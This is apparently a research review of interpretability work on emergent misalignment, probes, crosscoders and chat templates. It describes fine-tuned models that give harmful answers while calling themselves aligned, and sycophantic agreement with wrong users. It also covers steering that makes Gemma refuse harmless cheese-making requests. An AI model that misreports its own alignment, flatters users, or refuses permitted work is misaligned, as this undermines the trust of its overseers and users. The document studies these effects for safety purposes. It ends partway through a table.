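OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to a malicious character that the model acquires in fine-tuning. This would easily explain the finance model, but it is less clear why the same process should make the security model equally harmful and leave it identifying with an aligned assistant. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that code, security and legal data may strengthen traits that affect what a model does without much strengthening those that affect what it says about itself. This restates the finding more than it explains it, and they say it is still unknown which property of the data is responsible.

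The subject of the data is an obvious possible explanation, but the datasets also differ in origin. The finance, sports and medical datasets come from one earlier project, the legal and security datasets from another, and the insecure code from a third. Each source produced only one of the two kinds of persona, so differences in answer length, question wording or how blatant the bad advice is could also be responsible. To separate subject from style, researchers could rewrite the legal advice in the style of the financial advice, train on both versions and repeat the identity test.

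Some datasets may also make the harm easier to notice. Advice to put all one's savings into a risky investment is obviously reckless, whereas a subtle legal error looks like ordinary help. A model trained on obviously reckless advice might learn that it is reckless, while one trained on subtle errors might learn only to be wrong. This is speculation, and it does not yet explain why a model trained on subtle errors would then produce openly harmful answers about social groups.

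### Directions for harm and self-assessment

Weckauff and colleagues also looked inside their six Qwen models. At every eighth layer, they recorded the residual stream while a model wrote its answer, and averaged it over the tokens of that answer. They then computed two directions. The first is

harm direction = average activation for answers scored 3 or more − average activation for answers scored below 3

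The second vector is the same kind of difference for the self-assessment questions, between answers in which the model rated itself misaligned (a score of at least 0.5) and answers in which it rated itself aligned. Both vectors were scaled to length 1, and their cosine similarity was computed.

The cosine was close to zero in all six models. The researchers also trained probes on each task and measured their accuracy by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On their own tasks, the harm probes scored between 0.75 and 0.95 and did best in the middle layers, while the self-assessment probes scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards. Probes also worked well on activations from the other fine-tuned models, but neither type of probe worked reliably on the other task.

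Weckauff and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the models encode harmful behavior and self-assessment independently, which could explain how one can change without the other. But the directions were also nearly perpendicular in the finance, sports and medical models, whose self-reports matched their behavior. Since all six models share this property, it cannot explain why they differ. At most, independent encoding would make a mismatch possible, and something else would have to determine which models have one.

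That further cause could be how far training moved each model along each direction. In the earlier simplified network, where one number controls action and another controls report, fine-tuning can change both numbers or only the first, and the two directions stay perpendicular either way. By this account, training on financial advice would move a model along both directions, and training on legal advice would move it mainly along the harm direction. A cosine cannot show this because it ignores distance. Researchers would need to measure, on the same prompts, how far each fine-tuned model had shifted from the original Qwen along both directions.

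Comparisons between the models don't show two internal types either. The harm directions of the finance, sports and medical models had cosines of 0.65 to 0.81 with each other, and those of the legal and security models had a cosine of 0.81. But the medical model's direction was also similar to those of the legal and security models, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.72. The medical and legal models seem to produce harmful answers in much the same way, even though they describe themselves in opposite ways. The cosines between self-assessment directions varied more, from 0.13 for the finance and insecure-code models to 0.89 for the legal and security models.

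### When perpendicular directions are uninformative

The model writes prose about social groups, crime or health in the harmfulness test, but only a single word, a number or a reply in French or German in the self-assessment. Averaging over the tokens of a one-word answer gives the activation at that word, so the self-assessment direction may largely reflect which word the model wrote. This would explain why the self-assessment probes were so accurate as early as layer 8 and why they transferred so well between models, since every model answered the same questions with the same few words.

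Mixing question formats can also distort a direction. Vaugrante and colleagues found that the trivia models called themselves misaligned most readily when choosing between two words and least readily when giving a number. Suppose a model rates itself as misaligned in 80 percent of its word answers and 20 percent of its number answers, with equally many of each. Word answers then make up 80 percent of the "misaligned" set and 20 percent of the "aligned" set. Subtracting the aligned average from the misaligned average leaves 0.6 times the difference between writing a word and writing a number, mixed in with any difference in self-assessment. Weckauff and colleagues' formula does not separate the formats, so their direction could include a component like this.

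*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows how serious such problems can be. The study tested whether different kinds of reasoning have different internal states, but the format of the input alone was enough for a probe to separate the datasets perfectly. The paper recommends removing from the activations whatever format can predict and probing what remains, or using tasks that share a format.

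Even a single property can have different directions in different tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, using seven datasets that included trivia, biology and arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5 and did poorly on each other's datasets. The probes for two sets of general-knowledge questions were an exception, with a cosine above 0.7 and good transfer. The activations for most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between clusters.

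Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have no universal representation of truth, only task-specific ones. If they are right, we should expect a low cosine between the directions for writing a harmful essay and choosing the word "harmful", even if the model's conduct and self-image were closely connected. But their cutoff of 0.5 for calling a pair "orthogonal" is generous, so some of these pairs share more than the paper's title suggests, and the near-zero values in the Qwen models are lower than task differences alone might produce.

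Whether a probe transfers also depends partly on what the model is prompted to do. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognize true arithmetic statements transferred noticeably better to factual statements when the prompt included instructions, but still failed on harder tasks. The harmfulness and self-assessment prompts give the model different tasks, which could affect whether a probe transfers between them.

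Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing one direction for refusing requests also weakened a second direction, perpendicular to the first, in later layers.

A fairer comparison would use the same format for both tasks. The intentions test comes close, because the model chooses between two lettered options, much as it could choose between two descriptions of itself. Researchers could compute one direction from harmful and harmless choices in that test and another from the self-descriptions. If the two directions were still perpendicular, the objection about format would be much weaker.

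Steering would test causes more directly. Researchers could subtract the harm direction from the finance model and check whether it still chose the misaligned description. Doing the same to the legal model would show whether its behavior can improve without changing how it describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues used steering to study risk-taking and found mostly separate effects on self-descriptions and behavior, but their models had not been fine-tuned to change both.

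### Why insecure-code models describe themselves differently

Models trained on insecure code have given conflicting self-reports. In the original experiments, one such model rated its alignment at 40 out of 100, and the full GPT-4.1 code model rated its harmfulness at 0.59, above its measured score of 0.41. The Qwen model trained on insecure code never identified with the misaligned system.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions. Both newer studies used the same four formats to ask models to place themselves between aligned and misaligned. On that test, the code-trained versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.59, 0.35 and 0.25. The Qwen models trained on code, security and law scored from 0.28 to 0.41, similar to mini and nano but well below the full GPT-4.1.

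The choice between two systems turns a moderate shift like this into an all-or-nothing result, because Weckauff and colleagues repeated each trial ten times and took the majority answer. A model that chose the misaligned description in 20 percent of single attempts would choose it at least six times out of ten in fewer than 1 percent of trials. A model with a reported rate of zero may therefore still identify as misaligned in some single attempts, and a model with a rate near 100 percent may not always do so.

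The same training data also affects some models more than others. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on the insecure code and scored their answers to the eight standard questions from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
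| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

Since the damage varies this much, there is little reason to expect every model trained on this data to describe itself the same way. The Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on secure code, so not all of their decline comes from the security flaws.

Self-reports from these models may be unreliable in a more basic way. Costa and Vicente had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code. It also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly as the same character. Its ratings varied by at least four points on a six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 combinations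 of character and question, compared with two after training on secure code. The model still answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task with the same answer format, so it could still follow instructions.

They suggest that harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, as well as making its usual character worse. To look for this inside Qwen3 235B, they gave the model 1,000 descriptions of characters and measured how many directions the resulting activations effectively varied along. Their measure, the *participation ratio*, is

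(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one direction. Four directions with a variance of 1 each give 16/4 = 4, while a single direction with a variance of 4 gives 16/16 = 1. The ratio was lower after insecure code than after secure code or before training, most clearly in the last layers.

If characters blur together in this way, a model may have no stable persona behind both its advice and its self-description. It could then answer questions about gender roles as one persona and questions about its own values as another. But the questionnaires measured assigned characters, not the model's default one. Training on medical, financial and sports advice also made answers more extreme and less consistent in two Qwen models. The effect was smaller than with insecure code, but Costa and Vicente used gentler training settings for the advice datasets. Blurred characters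 therefore can't yet explain why insecure code produces inverted personas and financial advice produces coherent ones.

How harmful an insecure-code model appears also depends on the test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. Averaged over those models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions. On a separate test for discrimination, it produced a shift of 0.18, measured as a share of the gap between the original rate and 100 percent. If a model discriminated in 20 percent of its answers before training, a shift of 0.18 would raise that to about 34 percent.

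This matters for the Qwen model trained on insecure code, because the harmfulness test that Weckauff and colleagues used includes many prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. If a model behaved well in most conversations but failed on those prompts, it could describe itself as aligned and be fairly accurate about its general conduct but wrong about the situations in the test. Domingues and colleagues also found that models with the same rate on the standard questions often differed widely in particular behaviors, especially deception. A single question about whether a model is "aligned" or "misaligned" cannot capture such differences, even if the model knows its own tendencies perfectly.

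The title of an Alignment Forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, offers another reading. Training on insecure code might remove a model's restraint without giving it bad aims, so that it produces harmful text when a prompt invites it. Nearly every prompt in the harmfulness test invites harm, and an unfiltered model might still identify with an aligned assistant. To check this, researchers could give the insecure-code and finance models ordinary requests that do not invite harm. If only the finance model volunteered harmful advice, the difference in their self-descriptions would reflect a real difference in behavior, which the current test misses because nearly all its prompts invite harm.

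## Gemma before and after chat training

Most of the models discussed so far were chat models that researchers had trained further on one narrow kind of data. Chat training is a much larger change. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, before and after chat training. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. If chat training gave Gemma a new component that affects both what it says about itself and what it does, the crosscoder might show it as a latent that only the chat model uses.

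### One code and two decoders

The researchers run the same text through both models and record the residual stream at the same layer and token. The crosscoder's encoder reads both activations together and gives each latent one number, f, which is zero or positive. Two decoders then use these same numbers to rebuild the two activations:

base activation ≈ m + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

chat activation ≈ n + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

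Here m and n are constant vectors, p₁ is the first latent's direction in the base model and q₁ is its direction in the chat model. Because f is the same in both lines, a latent can differ between the models only in its two directions and their lengths. If the base model has no use for a latent, training should shrink p towards zero. Lindsey's team measured this with the *relative norm difference*:

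½ × (1 + (length of q − length of p) ÷ the larger of the two)

If q has length 1.0 and p has length 0.05, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. If p has length 0.9 instead, the score is ½ × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55. Minder and colleagues call a latent *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9, *shared* if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and *base-only* if it scores at most 0.1. The first latent is therefore chat-only and the second is shared. A chat-only latent can still have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

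They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma's 26 layers, using a mixture of web text and chat conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on a typical token. The two differed only in how training kept that number low, but this difference greatly affected the results.

### Latents that only looked new

The original crosscoder uses an *L1 penalty*, which adds f × (length of p + length of q) to the training loss for every latent. This discourages long directions and frequent activations. On Gemma, this version produced 3,176 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty itself creates many of them, in two ways.

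In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a base direction that is short but real. Take a concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, which should score 0.875. In a simplified loss, where f is 1 and the penalty's weight is 0.5, a base direction of length p costs

(0.25 − p)² + 0.5p = 0.0625 + p²

The loss is lowest at p = 0, so the crosscoder drops the concept from the base model and the score rises to 1. In the chat model, the concept is strong enough that including it lowers the loss, so the crosscoder keeps its direction, with length 0.75.

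*Latent decoupling* splits a concept that is equally strong in both models into two latents, which makes it look like two concepts, each exclusive to one model. A shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has an L1 penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent with lengths 0 and 1 and a base-only latent with lengths 1 and 0 also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent.

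The researchers developed *latent scaling* to find these false latents. For a latent with chat direction q, they find the multiplier β that minimizes the squared error between βfq and the base model's activations over many tokens. They fit a second multiplier to the chat model's activations and divide the base multiplier by the chat multiplier. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

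In the simplest case, a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, and β equals that strength times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the concept is present. If the strength is 2 and the shares are 90 percent in the chat model and 60 percent in the base model, β is 1.8 for the chat model and 1.2 for the base model. The base-to-chat ratio is 0.67, so the latent is not new, even if its norms make it look new. Fitting the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild reveals shrinkage, and fitting the part that it did rebuild reveals decoupling.

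The second crosscoder used *BatchTopK*, which has no penalty on length, so short base directions survive. It keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a shared concept uses two of these activations instead of one, so BatchTopK also discourages decoupling. The table counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

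| Fine-tuned model | L1: latents labeled new | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents labeled new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, then medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, then more reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

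BatchTopK labels far fewer latents as new than L1 does, but it finds more that are actually new. Among the 3,176 latents in each Gemma crosscoder that were most skewed towards the chat model, 301 from BatchTopK had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 from L1.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, about 85 percent of the latents are shared and 0.2 percent are chat-only. The method favors shared latents, so the low number of chat-only latents doesn't show that chat training added almost nothing new to Gemma. For example, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so the method favors it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. A version without this bias produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were wrongly identified as chat-only.

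A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new contexts. The L1 crosscoder's mistakes included 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with almost the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents were active mainly on different text, which suggests that chat training changed when Gemma uses those concepts but not how it represents them.

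### How much of the chat model the latents explain

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have no effect on what the model writes. To measure the effect, the researchers built a hybrid. They replaced the chat model's activation at layer 13 with the base model's, added the chat contributions fq of selected latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers. They calculated the *KL divergence* between the hybrid's predictions and the chat model's by multiplying the hybrid's probability for each possible next token by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the chat model's, then adding up the results. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical.

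Over 512 conversations, adding everything in the dictionary closed 59 percent of the gap between the base activations and the real chat model. Over the second to tenth tokens of the reply, where the gap was more than three times as large, it closed 78 percent. The researchers also split the 3,176 most chat-leaning BatchTopK latents in half. The more chat-specific half closed 50 percent of the early gap and the other half only 6 percent, so the relative norm difference identifies latents that help close the gap. But at most 134 of the 1,588 latents in the more chat-specific half are chat-only. Most of the others have a nonzero base direction, so this result does not show that new concepts account for the reduction in the gap.

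The crosscoder also misses a good deal. Over full replies, the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A component that links self-description to behavior could lie in the unreconstructed part, where no latent would reveal it.

Much of the difference is concentrated at the *chat template*, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. About 40 percent of the chat-only latents are active mainly on these markers. When the researchers used the chat model's activations only at the markers and the base model's everywhere else, they closed as much of the gap as with the 1,588 latents, or slightly more. The markers carry little content, but they come just before the reply, so they are a convenient place for the model to collect information about the request. Separately, the markers also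 affect how a model describes itself.

### Personal questions, false claims and refusals

The researchers read the text that activated each chat-only latent, guessed what the latent represented and tested the guess on prompts they wrote. Some latents concern ordinary tasks, such as summarizing, rewriting or the length of the requested answer. Others are closer to self-description or conduct. The numbers in this table are peak activations.

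| What the latent tracks | Prompt with high activation | Similar or contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) |
| Information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | A statement of dislike for French people (0) |
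| Stereotypes | A statement of dislike for French people (48) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) |

Another latent is active when the user states something false. Five latents are related to refusal. One was active on every sensitive prompt in the test, including a medical question about sex. Another becomes active only after the model has refused, almost always on template markers.

The latent for personal questions is the one most closely related to self-description. It activates on questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when they are about Gemma itself. This is compatible with the experiments on risk-seeking Gemma 3, where removing "you" from a question made little difference to the model's answers, because the latent tracks the kind of question asked. A model could recognize a question about itself with one component and take the content of its answer from another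 that also serves general questions.

The personal-question latent is also one of the least chat-specific of the 134. When the researchers fitted it to the rebuilt base activations, the ratio was 0.43, and only three chat-only latents scored higher. The latent that follows a refusal had a ratio of 0.06. The base model therefore seems to have a partial version of the concept already, which is plausible because ordinary text contains many interviews and conversations.

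### Steering tests of the latents

The hybrid experiment tested large groups of latents. Minder and colleagues report steering only two latents individually, the ones for harmful instructions and for stereotypes. They added each latent's chat direction to the activations of the prompt "How do I make cheese?" and let the chat model reply normally. With the harmful-instructions latent, Gemma said it could not give instructions for making cheese at home because the process needed special knowledge and safety precautions. With the stereotypes latent, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it then answered the question.

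The two replies differ in the way the latents' descriptions predict, which is good evidence that the latents affect the model's behavior. But there is only one published example for each latent. Steering with the stereotypes latent also worked best at five times its highest natural activation, and steering that strong may work through states that ordinary text never produces.

Minder and colleagues report no steering of the personal-question latent, so its effects on Gemma's behavior and self-descriptions are unknown. The latent is active on personal questions, but that does not prove it shapes the answers. The researchers also did not ask the model about itself while steering the refusal latents, which would have taken only a few extra prompts. A model steered to treat cheese-making as dangerous might call itself more cautious, or it might describe itself exactly as before.

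Personal questions and harmful requests have different latents, but they may still share a pathway. Harmful instructions and stereotypes also have different latents, yet both can push Gemma towards a refusal. A sparse dictionary tends to separate inputs that call for different treatment, but the separate latents may feed the same later components. For example, if chat training gave Gemma a general representation of the assistant, a personal question and a harmful request could each activate it through a different latent.

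### Stronger versions of existing components

Researchers using crosscoders have trouble distinguishing new components from old ones that chat training has strengthened. Comparing individual *attention heads* avoids part of this problem. Each attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens independently. A head keeps its position in the network through fine-tuning, so researchers can examine the same head before and after.

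Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, did this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice science questions that it answered correctly, then added a sentence in which the user named a wrong answer. They kept the questions on which the model switched to the user's answer. To find the heads responsible, they replaced one head's output at the last token with its output from the run without the opinion, and calculated how much of the original preference returned:

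share restored = (patched − with opinion) ÷ (without opinion − with opinion)

Each term is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. If that difference is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and −1.4 after the replacement, the head restores 0.6 of the 6 points lost, or 10 percent.

One group of attention heads, in the first 17 layers, carried the user's opinion to the last token, and another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer the model would give. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest opinion heads reduced sycophantic answers on these questions from 100 percent to 13.5 percent.

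Chen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the base model. They dropped the chat template and stated the wrong answer as a plain fact, because a base model has no settled convention about who "I" refers to. For a fair comparison, they used the same plain wording with the instruct model.

| Ten strongest heads in the instruct model | Mean effect in base model | Mean effect in instruct model | Overlap of the two models' top tens |
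|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads | 0.051 | 0.116 | 7 of 10 |
| Answer-retrieval heads | 0.117 | 0.118 | 9 of 10 |

Post-training more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry an opinion and barely changed the effect of the heads that retrieve answers. Choosing the ten strongest heads in the instruct model exaggerates this contrast somewhat, because some of them rank that high partly by chance and would look weaker in any other model. But the pattern does not depend on that choice. Across all the early heads, the effects in the two models had a correlation of 0.68 and a regression slope of 1.33, so they were spread about twice as widely in the instruct model (1.33 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 2). For the late heads, the same calculation gives 1.05. The two tests also differed in the chat template, which may account for part of the increase.

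Chen and colleagues did not ask the models whether they were sycophantic, so their results are evidence only about behavior. They show that post-training can strengthen one existing step of a process without changing the next. If the base model already has separate components for giving in to users and for describing how independent an assistant is, post-training could similarly amplify either one without the other. What the model says about itself would then differ from what it does, even though training had added nothing new to the network.

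### Finding small changes

The BatchTopK crosscoder found no new latents at all after medical or reasoning training. *Delta-Crosscoder* traces such failures to the training objective. A narrow fine-tune changes activations slightly and rarely, so a crosscoder gains more by spending its limited active latents on features common to both models. The new version adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

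‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − (f₁(q₁ − p₁) + f₂(q₂ − p₂) + …)‖²

A fifth of the latents are reserved for shared features and excluded from the sum in this term. The remaining latents must account for the difference between the two models. The training text also includes each model's replies to ordinary prompts, so the effects of fine-tuning appear in it more often.

The researchers tested ten narrow fine-tunes, including models trained on bad advice, false facts and a word-guessing game. They examined the top three latents for each and counted a success if steering and the most activating text both matched what the model had learned. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded in all ten cases, an earlier variant with designated shared latents in six, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder in four. As a control, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had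 nearly equal lengths in both copies, so the extra term did not create a false difference. The success criterion relies on judgment, though, and by default the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data.

For the models trained on bad advice, Delta-Crosscoder found two latents. One raised or lowered harmful answers, much like the persona latent in GPT-4o. The other controlled refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. Both latents also had these effects in the original chat models, before any harmful training, which again suggests that fine-tuning had made existing directions more active.

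One of the ten cases involved a statement about the model itself. Qwen2.5 7B had learned to favor cats by training on number sequences from another model. When the researchers subtracted the relevant latent and asked the model for its favorite animal, it avoided cats and said it had no favorite. When they added the latent to the original Qwen, it expressed affection for cats, dogs and elephants. The effects were weak and inconsistent on unrelated prompts.

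This is a causal effect of a single latent on a self-report, which the Gemma study lacks. The weak effects elsewhere don't show that report and behavior are separate, because a liking for cats has little chance to affect the answer to an open question about what is on the model's mind. A fairer test of behavior would ask the model to make choices, such as picking an animal for a story or a charity to support, and compare them with its stated favorite at the same steering strength.

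### Personas spread over many latents

Looking for one latent behind both self-description and conduct assumes that a trait has its own latent in the dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) provides evidence against that assumption. It extends the crosscoder to pairs of models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. This version reserves some latents for each model and fixes the other model's direction for those latents at exactly zero. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, it recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. The latents it found in the real models included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with each changed the models' answers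 accordingly.

They also computed *persona vectors* for Llama, which are steering vectors for character traits, without using the crosscoder. The highest cosine between each vector and any of the 131,072 latents was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination (a readiness to make things up). The best of that many random directions would reach only about 0.07, so the closest latents are related to the traits. But even the closest latent to the sycophancy vector accounts for only about 14 percent of that vector's squared length (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

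A combination of latents did much better. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the shared latents closest to Llama's sycophancy vector, averaged their Qwen directions, weighted by cosine similarity, and added the result to Qwen. Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way. The trait therefore seems to be spread across several latents that together transfer it from one model to the other.

If the assistant's character is spread across many latents in the same way, steering only Gemma's personal-question latent might not change the model's behavior, even if self-description and behavior share most of their causes. A persona vector would suit the test better because it can change many latents at once. But, as in the two-part vector example, it may change self-description through some latents and behavior through others.

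### Why narrow fine-tunes are easier to read

Much simpler tools than crosscoders can reveal what a narrow fine-tune was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original, then averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. Steering the models with these averages made them write text resembling their fine-tuning data, although the web texts were unrelated to it. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a steered Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

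The researchers gave these results to GPT-5, let it ask the models up to five questions, and had it work out the purpose of each fine-tune. It identified at least the general purpose in 91 percent of cases. The figure was 39 percent without the activation differences, even with 50 questions.

They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, because training includes no other text on which doing so would raise the loss. To test this, they computed the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along that direction with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they examined, and predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that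 replacing almost any direction did some damage.

Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the trace. One web text per ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, and with two web texts per example the steered output was close to normal. Some models, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, then learned the intended false facts less well.

Chat training covers a huge variety of requests, so it isn't useful for a model to represent any single topic all the time, and the researchers found little or no trace of one after ordinary chat training. When they compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with its base model, the narrow topic was still readable, even though the difference also included all of chat training. Training on documents about a single topic had left a more visible mark on the average activation than chat training had.

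This seems to conflict with the claim that crosscoders overlook narrow fine-tunes because the changes are small. Both can be true if much of the change is a constant shift. The separate constants m and n in the crosscoder equations above can absorb a shift that is the same on every token, so the crosscoder needs no latent to represent it, while subtracting average activations still reveals it.

The constant shift also matters for interpreting the strongest evidence so far for a shared pathway. In the risk experiments on Gemma 3, the adapter added almost the same vector to unrelated text as to gambles. This looks very much like the overfitting that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes, since every training example was a gamble with the same kind of answer. A constant push towards risk will also be present when someone asks the model about itself.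 Training on varied data could teach a model to become cautious or bold only when a request calls for it, and a question about its character might not. Repeating the risk experiment with unrelated text mixed into the training data would show whether the self-descriptions still change once the push is no longer constant.

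## The chat template and the "I'm just an AI" voice

In the experiments so far, training or steering changed models internally, which changed how they described themselves. The format of the prompt can also change how a model describes itself, even when the weights stay fixed. Chat models often answer questions about themselves with a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". How often they do so depends partly on the chat template, the markers on which many of Gemma's chat-only latents are active.

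### What a chat template does

A chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's software documentation, *Chat templates*, explains that programs store a conversation as a list of messages from the system (general instructions), the user and the assistant. The template turns this list into a single text, with special tokens that show who is speaking. The text usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and without it a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Each model learns its own convention for these markers in training. Two chat models built on the same Mistral 7B base use different markers, and either would do much worse with the other's.

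The chat template is part of the input, so researchers can remove it without changing the weights. They can isolate the effect of the format by running a chat model with and without the template, and the effect of the weights by running the base and chat models on the same plain text. Many studies run each model in its usual format, which changes the format and the weights at once.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, separated the effect of the chat template from that of the weights in 120 pairs of base and chat models. They measured how well each model predicted people's decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better 9.7 times as often as the chat model. The ratio was 5.0 when both received plain text and 5.3 when both received the template,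 so most of the base models' advantage came from the weights. But the study measured predictions about other people, not self-description or action, and self-description is more sensitive to format.

### Disclaimers and claims of feeling

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tested eight pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with one to nine billion parameters. The base models received the prompts as plain text, and the chat models received them both as plain text and in the chat template. The 40 prompts were split evenly among four types: questions about the model itself, unusual requests (such as explaining to aliens what it is), invitations to write anything, and factual questions. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each condition, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the 9,600 answers.

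The table gives the results for questions about the model. An "experiential statement" is one in which the model claims to feel, wonder or remember something.

| | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers with an experiential statement | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Average self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

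In all eight chat models, the template made disclaimers more common and experiential statements rarer. Of the 41-point difference in disclaimers between the first and last columns, 24 points come from the weights and 17 from the template. The template's effect may depend on the weights, so the split might be different if Maczan had also given the template to the base models, as Shapira and colleagues did.

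The new weights nearly tripled experiential statements on plain text, but the template then almost eliminated them. A study that ran each model only in its usual format would show only a small drop, from 5.5 to 1 percent, which could suggest that post-training makes models slightly less inclined to claim feelings.

Part of the change in disclaimers may reflect how much the models talk about themselves. Removing the template reduced both disclaimers and the self-reference score by about a third. When invited to write anything, the chat models scored 0.63 for self-reference with the template and 0.09 without it. The template may mainly cue the model to speak as itself, and disclaimers come with that role. The drop in self-reference can't explain the change in experiential statements, which became more common as self-reference fell.

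Plain text also leaves the model's task unclear. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings with the template, but wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it. The second answer could be a claim about the model or the start of a piece of fiction, and the scoring does not distinguish the two. Maczan found that the scores agreed perfectly with 87 hand-labeled answers on disclaimers, but reported no agreement figure for experiential statements, which are harder to judge.

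These results show that part of a chat model's self-description depends on format, so it can change while the weights stay the same. Any study that compares self-reports before and after fine-tuning therefore needs to use the same template for both. The results don't show that the model's values depend on format, because Maczan measured only what the models wrote and gave them no choices to make. Conduct may well depend on format too. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined models that had become less safe after learning to imitate another model's outputs. It reports that no single part of the template fully explained this loss of safety, but the format could substantially change its size.

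### Reproducing the template's effect with a vector

Maczan also looked for a direction behind the disclaimers in three of the chat models. Maczan computed a steering vector from middle-layer activations with and without a disclaimer, then added or subtracted twice that vector at every generated token. The table gives the share of answers with a disclaimer.

| Model | Plain text | Plain text, vector added | Template | Template, vector added | Template, vector subtracted |
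|---|---|---|---|---|---|
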